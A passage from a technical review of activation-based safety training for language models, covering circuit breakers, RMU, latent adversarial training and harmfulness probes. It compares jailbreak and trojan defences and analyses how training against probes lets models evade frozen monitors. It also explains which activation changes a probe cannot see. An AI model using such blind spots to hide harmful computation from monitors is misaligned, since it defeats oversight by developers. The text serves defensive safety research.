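It measures how far the distribution of activations on a harmful text x is from standard Gaussian noise, and it is zero when the two are identical. If the activations on every harmful text followed the same noise distribution, they would carry no information about which text the model had processed, and no later layer could recover that information.

The loss the researchers actually computed is weaker than this argument requires. In normal use, a network has one fixed activation for each token of a given text, not a distribution. In place of the KL term, they used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples, here activations on harmful texts and random noise. It can be zero even if each text still has its own recognizable activation, so long as the activations together are spread out like noise. The total loss also has no minimum, because the error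 on harmful answers can grow without limit.

The defence still gave considerable protection. After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the undefended Llama-2-7B scored as high as 0.74 on a harmfulness classifier, while the defended model scored between 0.08 and 0.13. The protection depended on changing the early layers. When the researchers froze the first ten layers while applying the defence, harmful fine-tuning worked about as well as it did on the undefended model.

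However, the method did not make the model more resistant to jailbreaks in ordinary use. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that stronger fine-tuning can defeat it and that it generalizes poorly to other kinds of harmful data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups it with defences that aim to remove harmful information from a model's activations, and also warns of notable limitations.

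### The model's own activation on a clean prompt

A target can also be an activation that the model already produces when it behaves well. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a plain question or request. The wrapped prompt contains the same words plus something that should make no difference, such as a jailbreak or the user's own (wrong) opinion. Activation consistency training uses the loss

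L = average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h_orig(clean)‖²

The original model's activation on the clean prompt is a constant in this formula, so no gradient flows through it. The shared tokens are the longest ending that the two prompts have in common. Training on all token positions proved unstable. The loss does not cover the model's answers.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether the idea could work by overwriting the activations on wrapped prompts with those from clean ones. With this change, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided going along with a user's wrong answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer achieved only 65%. Training reached 64%, so the network learned only part of the effect of overwriting.

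For jailbreaks, they compared the method with training the model to write the same answer to the wrapped prompt as to the clean one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, average attack success was 38.1% after training on activations and 5.7% after training on answers. But the model trained on activations answered 88.3% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while the one trained on answers answered only 75.5%. The two methods also changed the network differently. On Gemma 3 4B, training on answers made the model less sycophantic but increased the distance between its activations on clean and wrapped prompts, so a model's behaviour can become more consistent while its activations become less so.

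The loss is zero when the activations on all shared tokens exactly match the original ones at every layer. It doesn't cover the tokens of the jailbreak or the user's opinion, so the model can still use those tokens while it writes its answer.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to other internal quantities. One version uses the values inside each layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. Its loss is 1 − cos(wrapped, clean), which is zero when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Another version compares attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and its loss is zero when those weights match. Training on sycophancy with the feed-forward version cut Gemma-3-27B's sycophancy measure to 4% of its original value.

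But on some problems all the activation-based versions fail. Gemma models produce text resembling distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. All three activation losses made this worse, whereas training on answers almost eliminated it. For attacks that insert text after the prompt, the activation losses contributed almost nothing to training. This is probably because a language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the shared prompt don't depend on what comes later. The loss on those tokens is therefore zero before training begins, even though the model is still vulnerable.

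### Concentrating harm in one direction

RMU and representation noising aim to leave less harmful information in the activations, whereas Yang and colleagues designed COCA (short for concept concentration) to make that information easier to find. They argue that methods that edit activations along straight lines fail because the boundary between harmful and harmless text is curved, and that a model should first learn to straighten it.

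They support this with a theorem that is false as stated. The theorem is that any transformation that removes all information about harm, other than replacing every activation with a constant, distorts activations more than replacing each with the overall average would. But suppose harm affects only the first entry of h, and the second entry is unrelated to it. Replacing the first entry with its average then removes all information about harm and leaves the second untouched. They may still be right that concepts entangled with others are hard to remove cleanly in practice.

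COCA uses standard fine-tuning, with no loss on activations. GPT-4o first rewrites ordinary refusals into structured answers that reason about the request, list the concepts involved, check whether any are unsafe and then refuse. The model is then trained to produce these answers.

The connection to activations comes from a simplified model. It assumes a learned map that turns h into a new vector h̃, a "concept head" that predicts from h̃ whether the request is harmful (Z), and a "reply head" that predicts whether the model refuses or complies (Y). The loss is

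L = E[ℓ(Ẑ, Z) + ℓ(Ŷ, Y)] + (γ/2)(‖w_c‖² + ‖w_r‖²)

where ℓ is the prediction error, Ẑ and Ŷ are the predictions, w_c and w_r are the two heads' weight vectors, and γ is a small penalty on their size. Yang and colleagues derive that wherever training settles, the covariance between h̃ and Z is a multiple of w_c. The harmfulness of a request would then show up along one direction, where a linear probe could pick it up.

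Covariance captures only linear relations, so even in this simplified model, nonlinear information about harm could remain elsewhere. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the real model, unlike the simplified one, has no separate heads. They report that COCA makes models more robust to jailbreaks, including unfamiliar ones, when combined with methods that edit activations, so making harm readable is partly a step towards removing it.

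COCA's target is text, so its fine-tuning loss would be zero only if the model gave probability 1 to every token of the structured answers. In the simplified version, the penalty on the weights keeps the loss above zero.

### Whether any term rewards harmful output

In Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning experiment, one loss term rewarded toxic text and another penalized its detection. Target losses don't create this conflict. Representation Rerouting and RMU use harmful text only to compute activations, and neither has a term that makes the model more likely to write it. The same is true of Yousefpour and colleagues' loss, whose only term on output probabilities applies to safe text. Representation noising directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, and COCA rewards refusals.

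Activation consistency training is safe in this respect only if its training data are safe. Its target is the original model's activations on the clean prompt, so if the model complies with a plain harmful request, the loss trains it to comply with the wrapped version too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only examples where the model refused the clean prompt.

Retain losses can also preserve harmful knowledge, though less obviously. They reward keeping activations on harmless text unchanged, and that text may draw on the same knowledge as harmful text, as ordinary virology does. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that RMU worked better with general text from Wikipedia than with the retain sets first collected for it, which covered harmless biology and computing. The paper attributes this to the model relearning what it is supposed to forget when the retain text is too close to the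 hazardous material.

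## Latent adversarial training

Most of the losses described so far are computed from the activations, such as a probe's score or the distance to a target, but latent adversarial training (LAT) computes its loss from the model's output. A search procedure, called the adversary, adds a small vector to the activations to make the model misbehave, and training teaches the model to give a good answer anyway. The method adapts ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. Activations are continuous, so the adversary can use gradients to adjust them directly, which isn't possible with the discrete tokens of a prompt.

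### The inner and outer steps

Let L(h + δ, y) be the loss on a desired answer y when the later layers receive h + δ in place of h. It is −log of the probability that the model then gives to y. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the objective

min over θ of the average over examples of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h + δ, y) ]

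where ε is the greatest length the perturbation δ may have. The inner step searches for the worst δ. It moves δ along the gradient that raises the loss, shrinks it back to length ε if it has grown too long, and repeats. The outer step holds this δ fixed and updates the weights as usual, so that y becomes more likely despite the perturbation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT for comparison, gives typical settings: a bound of 6, 16 inner iterations for every 4 weight updates, and perturbations at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24.

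If g is the gradient of L with respect to h, then for a small perturbation δ, L(h + δ, y) is about L(h, y) + δ·g. The inner maximum is reached when δ points along g and has length ε, which gives L(h, y) + ε‖g‖. So for small ε, LAT roughly minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to changes in h.

Casper and colleagues wanted to fix failures that developers had not foreseen, rather than defend against someone who can edit activations. They reasoned that a failure may be easier to trigger by changing the network's activations than by finding the right text. These changes can also produce activations that no text would, so they clipped each entry of the altered activations to the range found in the current batch.

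They compared LAT with adversarial training on the input (for text, on the token embeddings) and with random perturbations of activations. They first planted trojans, which are hidden responses to a particular trigger, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. For an image classifier, LAT improved a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than input-level training did. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed trojans better than embedding-level training with one dataset and worse with another. Some configurations of all three methods entrenched a trojan further.

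### Aiming the perturbation at a particular harm

This adversary only makes the desired answer less likely, so it needs no examples of bad behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed it at a specific harmful answer. Each training example has a harmful request, a refusal y_safe and a harmful answer y_harm. The losses for the adversary and the model are

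L_attack = −log P(y_harm) − log(1 − P(y_safe))

L_defense = −log P(y_safe) − log(1 − P(y_harm))

with both probabilities computed from the perturbed activations. The inner step minimizes the first loss by changing δ, and the outer step minimizes the second by changing the weights. A third loss, computed without perturbations, keeps the model helpful on harmless requests. L_attack does reward harmful output, but it changes only δ, so the weights never move towards a harmful answer on its account. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at four layers, each with its own bound, and only at the tokens of the prompt.

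On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate over direct requests and five kinds of attack was 19.6%. Ordinary refusal training lowered it to 6.0%, and refusal training with LAT lowered it to 1.8%. (The LAT model was also trained under perturbations of its token embeddings, which may account for some of the difference.) Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Five models that other researchers had given trojans still responded harmfully to the trigger after preference training alone, but adding LAT largely removed the behaviour, even without knowledge of the trigger.

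For unlearning, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with RMU, which drives activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. The forget loss became the average of ‖h + δ − c·u‖², which gives this variant of LAT a geometric target that the basic method lacks. After brief retraining on two hazardous examples, accuracy on the biology questions was 50.3% for RMU alone and 43.0% for the combination. Each method was run three times, and the error ranges overlap.

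Later work is less clear about how much LAT adds. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit breakers with and without LAT to 6.9-billion-parameter language models. The two versions performed about equally well overall, though the one with LAT resisted some prompt-based attacks better. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid the safeguards in both versions.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) uses no harmful requests in training. Instead, it trains Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while the adversary pushes it to agree. Attack success fell to nearly zero after 30 steps. The reason is less clear, because training with the labels reversed, so that the model agreed with the bad statements, eventually lowered attack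 success too, though it made the model much less capable. Some of the protection may therefore come from training under perturbations, regardless of the statements' content.

In one of their tests, which used harmless prompts that look toxic, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53%, their own version 66% and the standard LAT model 99%. But Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, had found that a LAT model based on Llama-3-8B complied with 98% of the risky-sounding harmless requests in another test. The prompts in the newer test are harder, because its makers picked ones that widely used models refuse, and the base models also differ. So LAT can cause excessive refusal, but it doesn't always.

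### Whether the adversary is a monitor

LAT's basic loss rises when the perturbed model gives a bad answer, and it has no term that rises when a detector flags something suspicious. The inner maximum might still count as a detector on Byrnes's wide definition, because it takes in an activation and returns a number. But that number measures how easily a perturbation can make the output harmful, and a model lowers it by becoming more resistant to such perturbations. Moving a harmful computation to where some probe can't detect it would not lower the loss by itself, since the loss contains no probe and δ can point in any direction.

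Latent adversarial training (LAT) and Elazar and Goldberg's fairness training both have min-max objectives. In the fairness training, an adversary reads the network's activations, and the objective rewards the network for hiding information from it. LAT's adversary changes the activations instead, and the loss falls when the output stays safe despite those changes.

LAT may favor activations that a probe can read easily. Suppose the activation is h = (2, 1), as in the frozen-probe example, and the later layers refuse a harmful request with probability sigmoid(w·h), where w is again (1, 0). The model then refuses with probability 0.88. The most damaging perturbation of length 1.5 is δ = (−1.5, 0), which cuts the probability to 0.62. If training raises the first entry of h to 4, the model refuses with probability 0.92 even under that perturbation. The detector penalty pushed this entry down,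 but LAT can push it up, because a larger entry makes refusal under attack more likely and also makes the harmful request easier for a probe to detect.

A real network has other ways to lower the loss. It can refuse everything, which requires no sign of harm, and only the loss on harmless requests discourages this. It can also make its activations longer. Transformer layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so doubling every entry of h changes little for the next layer but halves the relative size of a perturbation of length 6. The objective therefore doesn't guarantee more readable activations, though it contains no direct incentive to make them less readable.

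Yu and colleagues' own method, ReFAT, comes closest to putting a detector inside LAT. Instead of searching for δ, it uses the refusal direction r, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests scaled to length 1. The component along r also predicts whether a request is harmful, so r works as a simple probe. On a random share of training passes, ReFAT removes this component from the activations on harmful requests,

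h′ = h − (r·h)r

and trains the model to refuse anyway. The method recomputes r every four steps, much as a developer might keep refitting a probe. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) describes a similar method that removes only selected entries of the refusal signal.

ReFAT's loss depends only on the model's answer, so it still isn't a detector penalty. If g′ is the gradient of that loss with respect to h′, the gradient with respect to h is g′ − (r·g′)r, which is perpendicular to r. A penalty on a probe with weight vector r would have a gradient along r. So on these passes, ReFAT doesn't train the model to shrink the component the probe measures, but it does reward the model for representing harm in other directions too. The component along r could then matter less to the model's decisions, while a new probe would have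 more signals to find.

ReFAT also shows that training against perturbations in any direction doesn't protect against every attack. In a test that removed the refusal direction, the original Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 53.3% of the time, the LAT model 45.0%, and the ReFAT model 10.4%. A likely reason is that removing a whole component at every layer is a larger change than LAT's bounded perturbations at a few layers. However, Yu and colleagues used a LAT model that others had trained, so differences in training could also matter.

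The choice of layer also affects coverage. When Merzouk and colleagues restricted the perturbation to one layer of Qwen3-8B, layers 8 to 16 gave the most protection, and the embedding and final layers gave much less. Raising the bound above 1 brought little further improvement. Casper and colleagues also found LAT sensitive to the layer and saw no principled way to choose the perturbation's size. Targeted LAT also depends on the harmful requests and answers in its training data, although the personality statements show that protection can extend well beyond them. Finally, a few gradient steps may miss the worst perturbation within the bound, and training then never corrects the failure that perturbation would have exposed.

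### How the refusal signal changed

The objective doesn't determine how training affects readability, so the effect has to be checked inside a trained model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the base model, one trained under perturbations of the token embeddings, and one trained with LAT at layer 4. They used Casper and colleagues' code to train the latter two. They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair.

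Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds perpendicular directions, called components, in order of how much of these differences they account for. If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, component k accounts for the share σ_k²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The results were:

| Model | First component | Second component | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
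| LAT | 54% | 20% | about 74% |

Abbas and colleagues found that LAT made the refusal signal more concentrated, although they had expected it to spread the signal over more directions. This concentration also made the model slightly less robust to the removal of its own refusal direction. They conclude that a single vector now approximates the signal better. But the first component rose by only about 5 percentage points and the second accounts for most of the increase, so it seems more accurate to say that LAT concentrated the signal in a plane.

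These percentages are shares of a total, so they would rise if the other differences between the two sets of instructions shrank, even if the refusal signal stayed the same size. The pairs also weren't matched by topic. One harmful example asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, while a harmless one asks for tips on staying healthy. Some of what SVD found may therefore reflect subject matter or wording.

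In a second analysis, Abbas and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, and found that harmful and harmless instructions overlapped more after LAT than before. Both results can be right, though they seem to conflict, because the directions in which activations vary most need not be the ones that separate harmful from harmless. Neither analysis measures how well a monitor would work. The evidence on concentration comes from one model and one method of measurement, and the paper does not report any probe's AUROC before and after training. Merzouk and colleagues do not yet have evidence of this kind for their method. As the next step, they propose a probe that compares the direction their training produces with a refusal direction.

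## Can a target loss be rewritten as a monitor penalty?

A detector penalty trains the model to lower a score computed from an activation. Circuit breakers can be described the same way with very little algebra, and this is the strongest formal argument that the two kinds of training are the same.

### Rerouting as a detector with a template

Take one token of a harmful text. The original model never changes, so its activation h_orig on that token is a constant, and so is the direction w = h_orig/‖h_orig‖. The rerouting loss becomes

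L_s = ReLU(w·h/‖h‖)

This is a linear probe without a bias term, applied to the activation after scaling it to length 1. The probe's weight vector is the original model's activation at that token, also scaled to length 1. For h_orig = (2, 1), the weight vector is (0.89, 0.45), and the activation (0, 1) scores 0.45, the same as the loss in the earlier example.

Some detector penalties have almost exactly this form. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models to be less harmful or more honest with a term that, for a single linear probe, is

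max(0, 1 + w·h + b)

averaged over the tokens the model writes, where w·h + b is the score of a probe for harmfulness or dishonesty. Like the rerouting loss, this one is zero beyond a boundary. The paper even lists Representation Rerouting among the approaches it builds on. To get from one loss to the other, a developer would swap the weight vector, move the boundary, drop the rescaling and apply the loss to the model's own answers instead of prewritten ones.

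RMU's forget loss works too. Since u has length 1,

‖h − c·u‖² = ‖h‖² − 2c(u·h) + c²

so the corresponding "detector" gives high scores to activations that are long or have a small component along u.

Nearly any training loss can be rewritten as a monitor penalty. Ordinary refusal training penalizes the model for being unlikely to refuse, and that likelihood is a score computed from its last-layer activations. The retain loss ‖h − h_orig‖ penalizes the output of a change detector, although its purpose is to keep activations on harmless text close to those that existing probes were trained on. If the retain loss counts as training against a latent monitor, the phrase no longer describes what the critics are worried about.

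Before training, the template detector could not distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The model is still identical to the original, so every token scores exactly 1, whether it comes from a weapons manual or a cake recipe. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, compared with about 0.96 for Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes. The detector contains no information about harm, which comes instead from the developers' sorting of texts into a circuit breaker set and a retain set.

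Training then makes the detector informative. Its score falls on harmful text and stays near 1 on harmless text, so its AUROC as a detector of harm falls from 0.5 towards 0. An AUROC of 0 is as useful as an AUROC of 1, because an operator can reverse the detector's output. By contrast, a good harm probe starts with an AUROC near 1, and lowering its scores on harmful text moves the AUROC towards 0.5, where the probe is useless. Zou and colleagues plotted the cosine score for Llama-3-8B while the model processed the opening words of a harmful answer, before it had generated anything itself. The cosine changed dramatically from layer 10 onwards. The norms of the activations also often became much larger, although the loss doesn't depend on them.

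Rerouting may still damage real harm probes as a side effect. If a probe has the weight vector (1, 0), it gives the original activation (2, 1) a raw score of 2. Rerouting could turn that activation to (−1, 2), which scores −1, so the probe no longer flags the text. Rerouting could also turn the activation to (1, −2), which still has a positive score. Both results satisfy the loss, so the algebra doesn't determine what happens to an existing probe.

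### The monitor inside a circuit breaker

In 2024, soon after the circuit breaker paper came out, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued that he could see only one plausible explanation of how circuit breakers work, which is that the model classifies the text as harmful or harmless and scrambles its own activations if the text is harmful. If so, the model must contain a classifier, and Roger thought it should be possible to extract an accurate harmfulness probe from the nearby layers and use that instead, without any scrambling. He compared a circuit breaker to a probe that runs at every token position and flags the text if any position looks harmful.

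The two losses support him. Write the new activation as h = h_orig + d, where d is the change that the adapters produce. On harmless text, the retain loss is zero only if d = 0. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is zero only if h·h_orig is zero or negative, which means that

d·h_orig ≤ −‖h_orig‖²

For the dot product to be this negative, d must be at least as long as h_orig. In the move from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), for example, d is (−3, 1) and d·h_orig is −5, exactly −‖h_orig‖². So if a network satisfied both losses perfectly, its adapters would do nothing on harmless text and make a large change on harmful text, which would require them to tell the two apart. Real training only approximates this, with no guarantee for texts unlike those in the training sets.

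The losses also penalize this internal classifier's mistakes, as in the training of an ordinary classifier. If it misses a harmful text, the activations stay unchanged and the rerouting loss stays near 1. If it reacts to a harmless text, the retain loss rises. Under a detector penalty, by contrast, the loss falls whenever the detector misses something.

If Roger is right, rerouting builds a monitor into the model and connects it to something that ruins the output. That is much more like deploying a monitor than training against one, which is what worries critics of training on interpretability tools. Roger didn't claim that rerouting trains against a monitor. He objected that people were excited about a complicated method when a plain probe might work as well.

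Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the circuit breaker paper, replied under the name Dan H. He accepted that a defence based on detection might perform about as well. He had also gradually come to see RMU, which he helped develop as an unlearning method, as closer to circuit breaking with only a bit of unlearning, because it destroys some information the model needs, but that information can be recovered. He described unlearning as "grab concept and delete it" and circuit breaking as "grab concept and put an internal tripwire around it". He didn't know which would be more effective or easier to use.

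This distinction matters a lot for monitoring. A probe can't find a concept that has been deleted, but a tripwire has to detect the concept to work, so the information must be somewhere in the network. The scrambling may still have destroyed it at the layer where the old probe was reading.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, reach a similar view of RMU by comparing it to a backdoor attack, which trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. They argue that RMU accidentally turns words from the forget set into triggers, and that it hides knowledge instead of erasing it. To test this, they took general-knowledge questions from MMLU and replaced one of the wrong answers with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. Changing a wrong answer shouldn't make these questions harder, but it lowered an RMU-trained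 model's accuracy by 19%.

This supports the tripwire reading but also shows that a tripwire can be crude. Training pushes the internal classifier to separate the forget set from the retain set. RMU's retain set is Wikipedia text, so the name of a virus may be enough to tell them apart. Rerouting's retain set includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which should force a finer distinction. The effect also occurs with losses on the model's outputs. Six unlearning methods that use such losses did worse in the same test, with an average fall in accuracy of 43%.

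### Probes against rerouting

If a circuit breaker is in effect a monitor that scrambles the representations it flags, a good external monitor should work about as well. Roger estimated a 70% chance that careful probing with the same training and evaluation data would match or beat circuit breakers. About a month later, Zou and colleagues released their code and updated their paper with a comparison.

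They trained two probes on the circuit breaker and retain sets, a linear one and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The probes read layer 16 of Mistral-7B and the final layer of Llama-3-8B. If a probe flagged any token of an answer, the system stopped the answer and gave a refusal. Any detector can block more attacks by allowing more false alarms, so they chose thresholds at which the probes refused about as many harmless requests from real users as the rerouted models did (3.6% on Mistral and 6.2% on Llama-3).

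The average attack success rates, over harmful requests alone and four kinds of attack, were:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| MLP probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Representation Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

(The five individual results for the linear probe on Mistral average 17.2%, so the 19.0% may be a slip. The ranking is the same either way.)

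Even the linear probe blocked most of the attacks, but rerouting had the lowest average compliance rate on both models. On Mistral, though, the MLP probe did better than rerouting against human-written jailbreaks (5.2% against 6.8%) and direct changes to the input embeddings (13.0% against 15.7%). Some of the overall gap came from harmful requests with no attack. Mistral complied with 12.5% of these under the MLP probe and 4.9% under rerouting, while Llama-3 complied with 5.8% and 1.2%. The probes failed to recognize some ordinary harmful answers at the threshold they had to use.

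Zou and colleagues point out that this is a weaker test, because the attacker did not know about the probe or optimize against it. Roger had earlier worried about a bias in the other direction, since an attack on a rerouted model doesn't directly target its internal classifier either. He agreed that this objection did not apply here, because the attacks targeted neither classifier. But that also means the figures provide little evidence about how either defence would fare against someone who knew how it worked.

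Roger spent a day experimenting with the released code and conceded that his prediction had been wrong. He thought the linear probes were reasonable. A small mistake had given them less training data than rerouting, but it made little difference. The rerouted Llama-3 also handled new kinds of misuse better than he had expected. He noticed it usually refused outright, whereas the paper's main illustration shows a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. He called it a surprisingly strong classifier of harmful prompts and could not explain why it was better than other classifiers.

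He still had doubts about what the result meant. He expected probes to do as well as rerouting if somebody worked as hard on them as Zou and colleagues had on rerouting, trying different datasets, layers and losses. He suspected that rerouting did better only because its settings were well chosen. He thought it would be odd if training a model on a proxy generalized better than training a classifier directly.

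Another possible explanation, raised by a commenter, is that rerouting did better because it had more parameters to adjust. It trains adapters in 21 layers, while a linear probe trains one weight vector. A fairer comparison would keep the adapters and the retain loss but replace the rerouting loss with a classifier's loss. Roger had briefly tried a classifier with adapters, and it did worse than the linear probe. He suspected that it had overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training texts. He had not included a retain loss, which might have helped. His result counts slightly against the commenter's explanation, but the attempt was quick, and the proper experiment would be easy enough to run.

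Probes have improved since. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a later study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, including Roger, found that linear probes match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes are about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers against a fixed set of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its best probes read every layer and did worse when they read fewer, whereas the 2024 probes read only one. These results make Roger's predicted draw more plausible. But both studies compare probes with other classifiers, so they don't show how the better probes would do against rerouting.

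The probes in this comparison of defences monitored a model but were not used to train it, so the model was under no pressure to lower their scores.

### Four properties that separate the cases

The names "target loss" and "detector penalty" describe how a developer writes a loss. Four other properties better indicate whether training is likely to damage monitoring.

A loss's blind set consists of the changes to activations that leave the loss unchanged. If the harmful computation can continue using only these changes, the loss cannot prevent it. A single linear probe, for example, has a very large blind set.

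It also matters whether the reference, which the loss measures the model against, is fixed or moving. A moving reference can adapt as the model changes, as the adversary in fairness training does. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models quickly evaded frozen probes and went on behaving harmfully. With probes updated after every training step, the behaviour itself improved. The network that a probe reads can also be fixed, as when a reward probe runs on a frozen copy of the model.

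If another term in the objective rewards the harmful behaviour, training favours a model that keeps the behaviour but is no longer detected. For example, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a task where a model can earn full reward by opening a file that its instructions tell it not to read.

The last property is whether gradients pass through the scored activations, as they do when a probe is part of the loss but not when its score is used as a reward. Fel and colleagues tested this with a harmfulness probe on two models. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the same probe supplied only a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They ran each setting once, but the difference is large.

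The table applies these properties to five methods. The blind sets refer only to the layers where each loss acts.

| Method | Blind set | Fixed or moving reference | Does another term reward harmful behaviour? | Do gradients pass through the scored activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | Changes in length, turns that keep the angle to the original, and anything beyond 90° | Fixed: the original activation at each token | No | Yes |
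| RMU | Changes that keep the distance to the target the same | Fixed: one random vector | No | Yes |
| Latent adversarial training | Changes that leave the output under perturbation the same | Moving: the adversary keeps searching for new perturbations | No | They pass through the activations, but from the output and not from a score |
| Frozen-probe penalty | Changes at right angles to the probe's weight vector | Fixed: the probe | In some experiments | Yes |
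| Probe reward | Changes that leave the scores of the model's responses the same | Either: developers can freeze or refit the probe, and can run it on a frozen copy | Often, if the task itself rewards the behaviour | No |

The two detector penalties in the table differ from each other as much as they differ from the target losses. A probe reward blocks the gradient that a frozen-probe penalty uses, and rerouting is like the frozen-probe penalty in this respect.

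The closest pair is rerouting and the frozen-probe penalty. In the 2026 frozen-probe experiments, the only other loss term kept the model's outputs on harmless prompts close to the original model's, so nothing rewarded harmful answers. This version matches rerouting in three of the four columns, all but the blind set, yet its models kept giving harmful answers, while rerouting made such answers much rarer. The two studies also used different data and training procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the blind set. Making the blind set somewhat smaller may not be enough to reduce harmful answers, since sixteen frozen nonlinear probes at one layer did about as badly as a single linear probe. Rerouting's template is different at every token, so its blind set has a very different shape.

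## Which changes to the activations each loss cannot see

Each loss's blind set follows from its formula, and the derivations show whether a harmful computation could continue inside it.

### Probe penalties

A linear probe gives an activation h the raw score w·h + b. If training adds a vector Δ to h, the score changes by w·Δ, so the penalty stays the same exactly when w·Δ = 0, which means Δ is at right angles to w. If h has d entries, these changes form a space of d−1 dimensions. In Llama-3-8B that is 4,095 out of 4,096, and ten probes at the same layer would still leave at least 4,086.

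Averaging activations enlarges the set of changes that don't affect the loss. Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning penalty scored the mean activation of a whole batch, so one token's component along w could rise without changing the penalty as long as the other tokens' components fell by the same total.

With a nonlinear probe, the set of activations that share a score can be curved, but it still has d−1 dimensions wherever the score is smooth and has a nonzero gradient. The same is true of target losses, because they also compute one number per activation. The losses differ in where they are lowest. A probe penalty keeps falling as the activation moves further against w, regardless of the components orthogonal to w. The rerouting loss is zero for half of all directions, while RMU's forget loss is zero at a single point.

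### What equal averages hide from a linear probe

After training, an operator can fit a new probe. Let m₁ be the mean activation on harmful texts and m₀ the mean on harmless texts. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if m₁ = m₀. Convex losses include the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

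The proof has two halves. Suppose first that both means equal m. For a convex loss, the average loss over a set of predictions is at least the loss of the average prediction (this is Jensen's inequality). A linear probe's average prediction is w·m + b on both classes, so it does no better than guessing that number every time. Now suppose that the means differ. Start from the best constant guess, which is the share π of harmful texts, with w = 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to w is then

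π(1−π)(m₀ − m₁)

This is not zero, so a small change in w improves on the constant guess.

A frozen-probe penalty can close the gap between the means only along w. If m₁ − m₀ is (2, 1) and w is (1, 0), a gap of (0, 1) remains, and a retrained probe will detect it. Deleting the component along w removes the whole linear signal only if w is parallel to m₁ − m₀. Logistic regression usually gives a different direction, because its solution also depends on how the entries vary together.

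Iterative nullspace projection, an older erasure method, fits a probe, deletes the directions the probe used, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of BERT, an early language model. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 dimensions, yet a new classifier still did better than always guessing the most common class. Their own method, which works from the class means, deleted only 17 dimensions.

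Even equal means leave a lot for other readers to find. Suppose the first entry of h is 1 for chemistry texts and −1 for political ones, and the second entry depends on topic and harmfulness together:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Harmful chemistry | (1, 1) |
| Harmful politics | (−1, −1) |
| Harmless chemistry | (1, −1) |
| Harmless politics | (−1, 1) |

If all four kinds are equally common, both means are (0, 0) and no linear probe helps. But the product of the two entries is 1 on every harmful text and −1 on every harmless one, and a small neural network can learn to compute it. A linear probe would also work perfectly if an operator used it only on chemistry texts.

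Both happen with real data. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) erased gender from word vectors. Deleting two directions cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after 30 directions were deleted. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used Belrose and colleagues' method on chest X-ray embeddings to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

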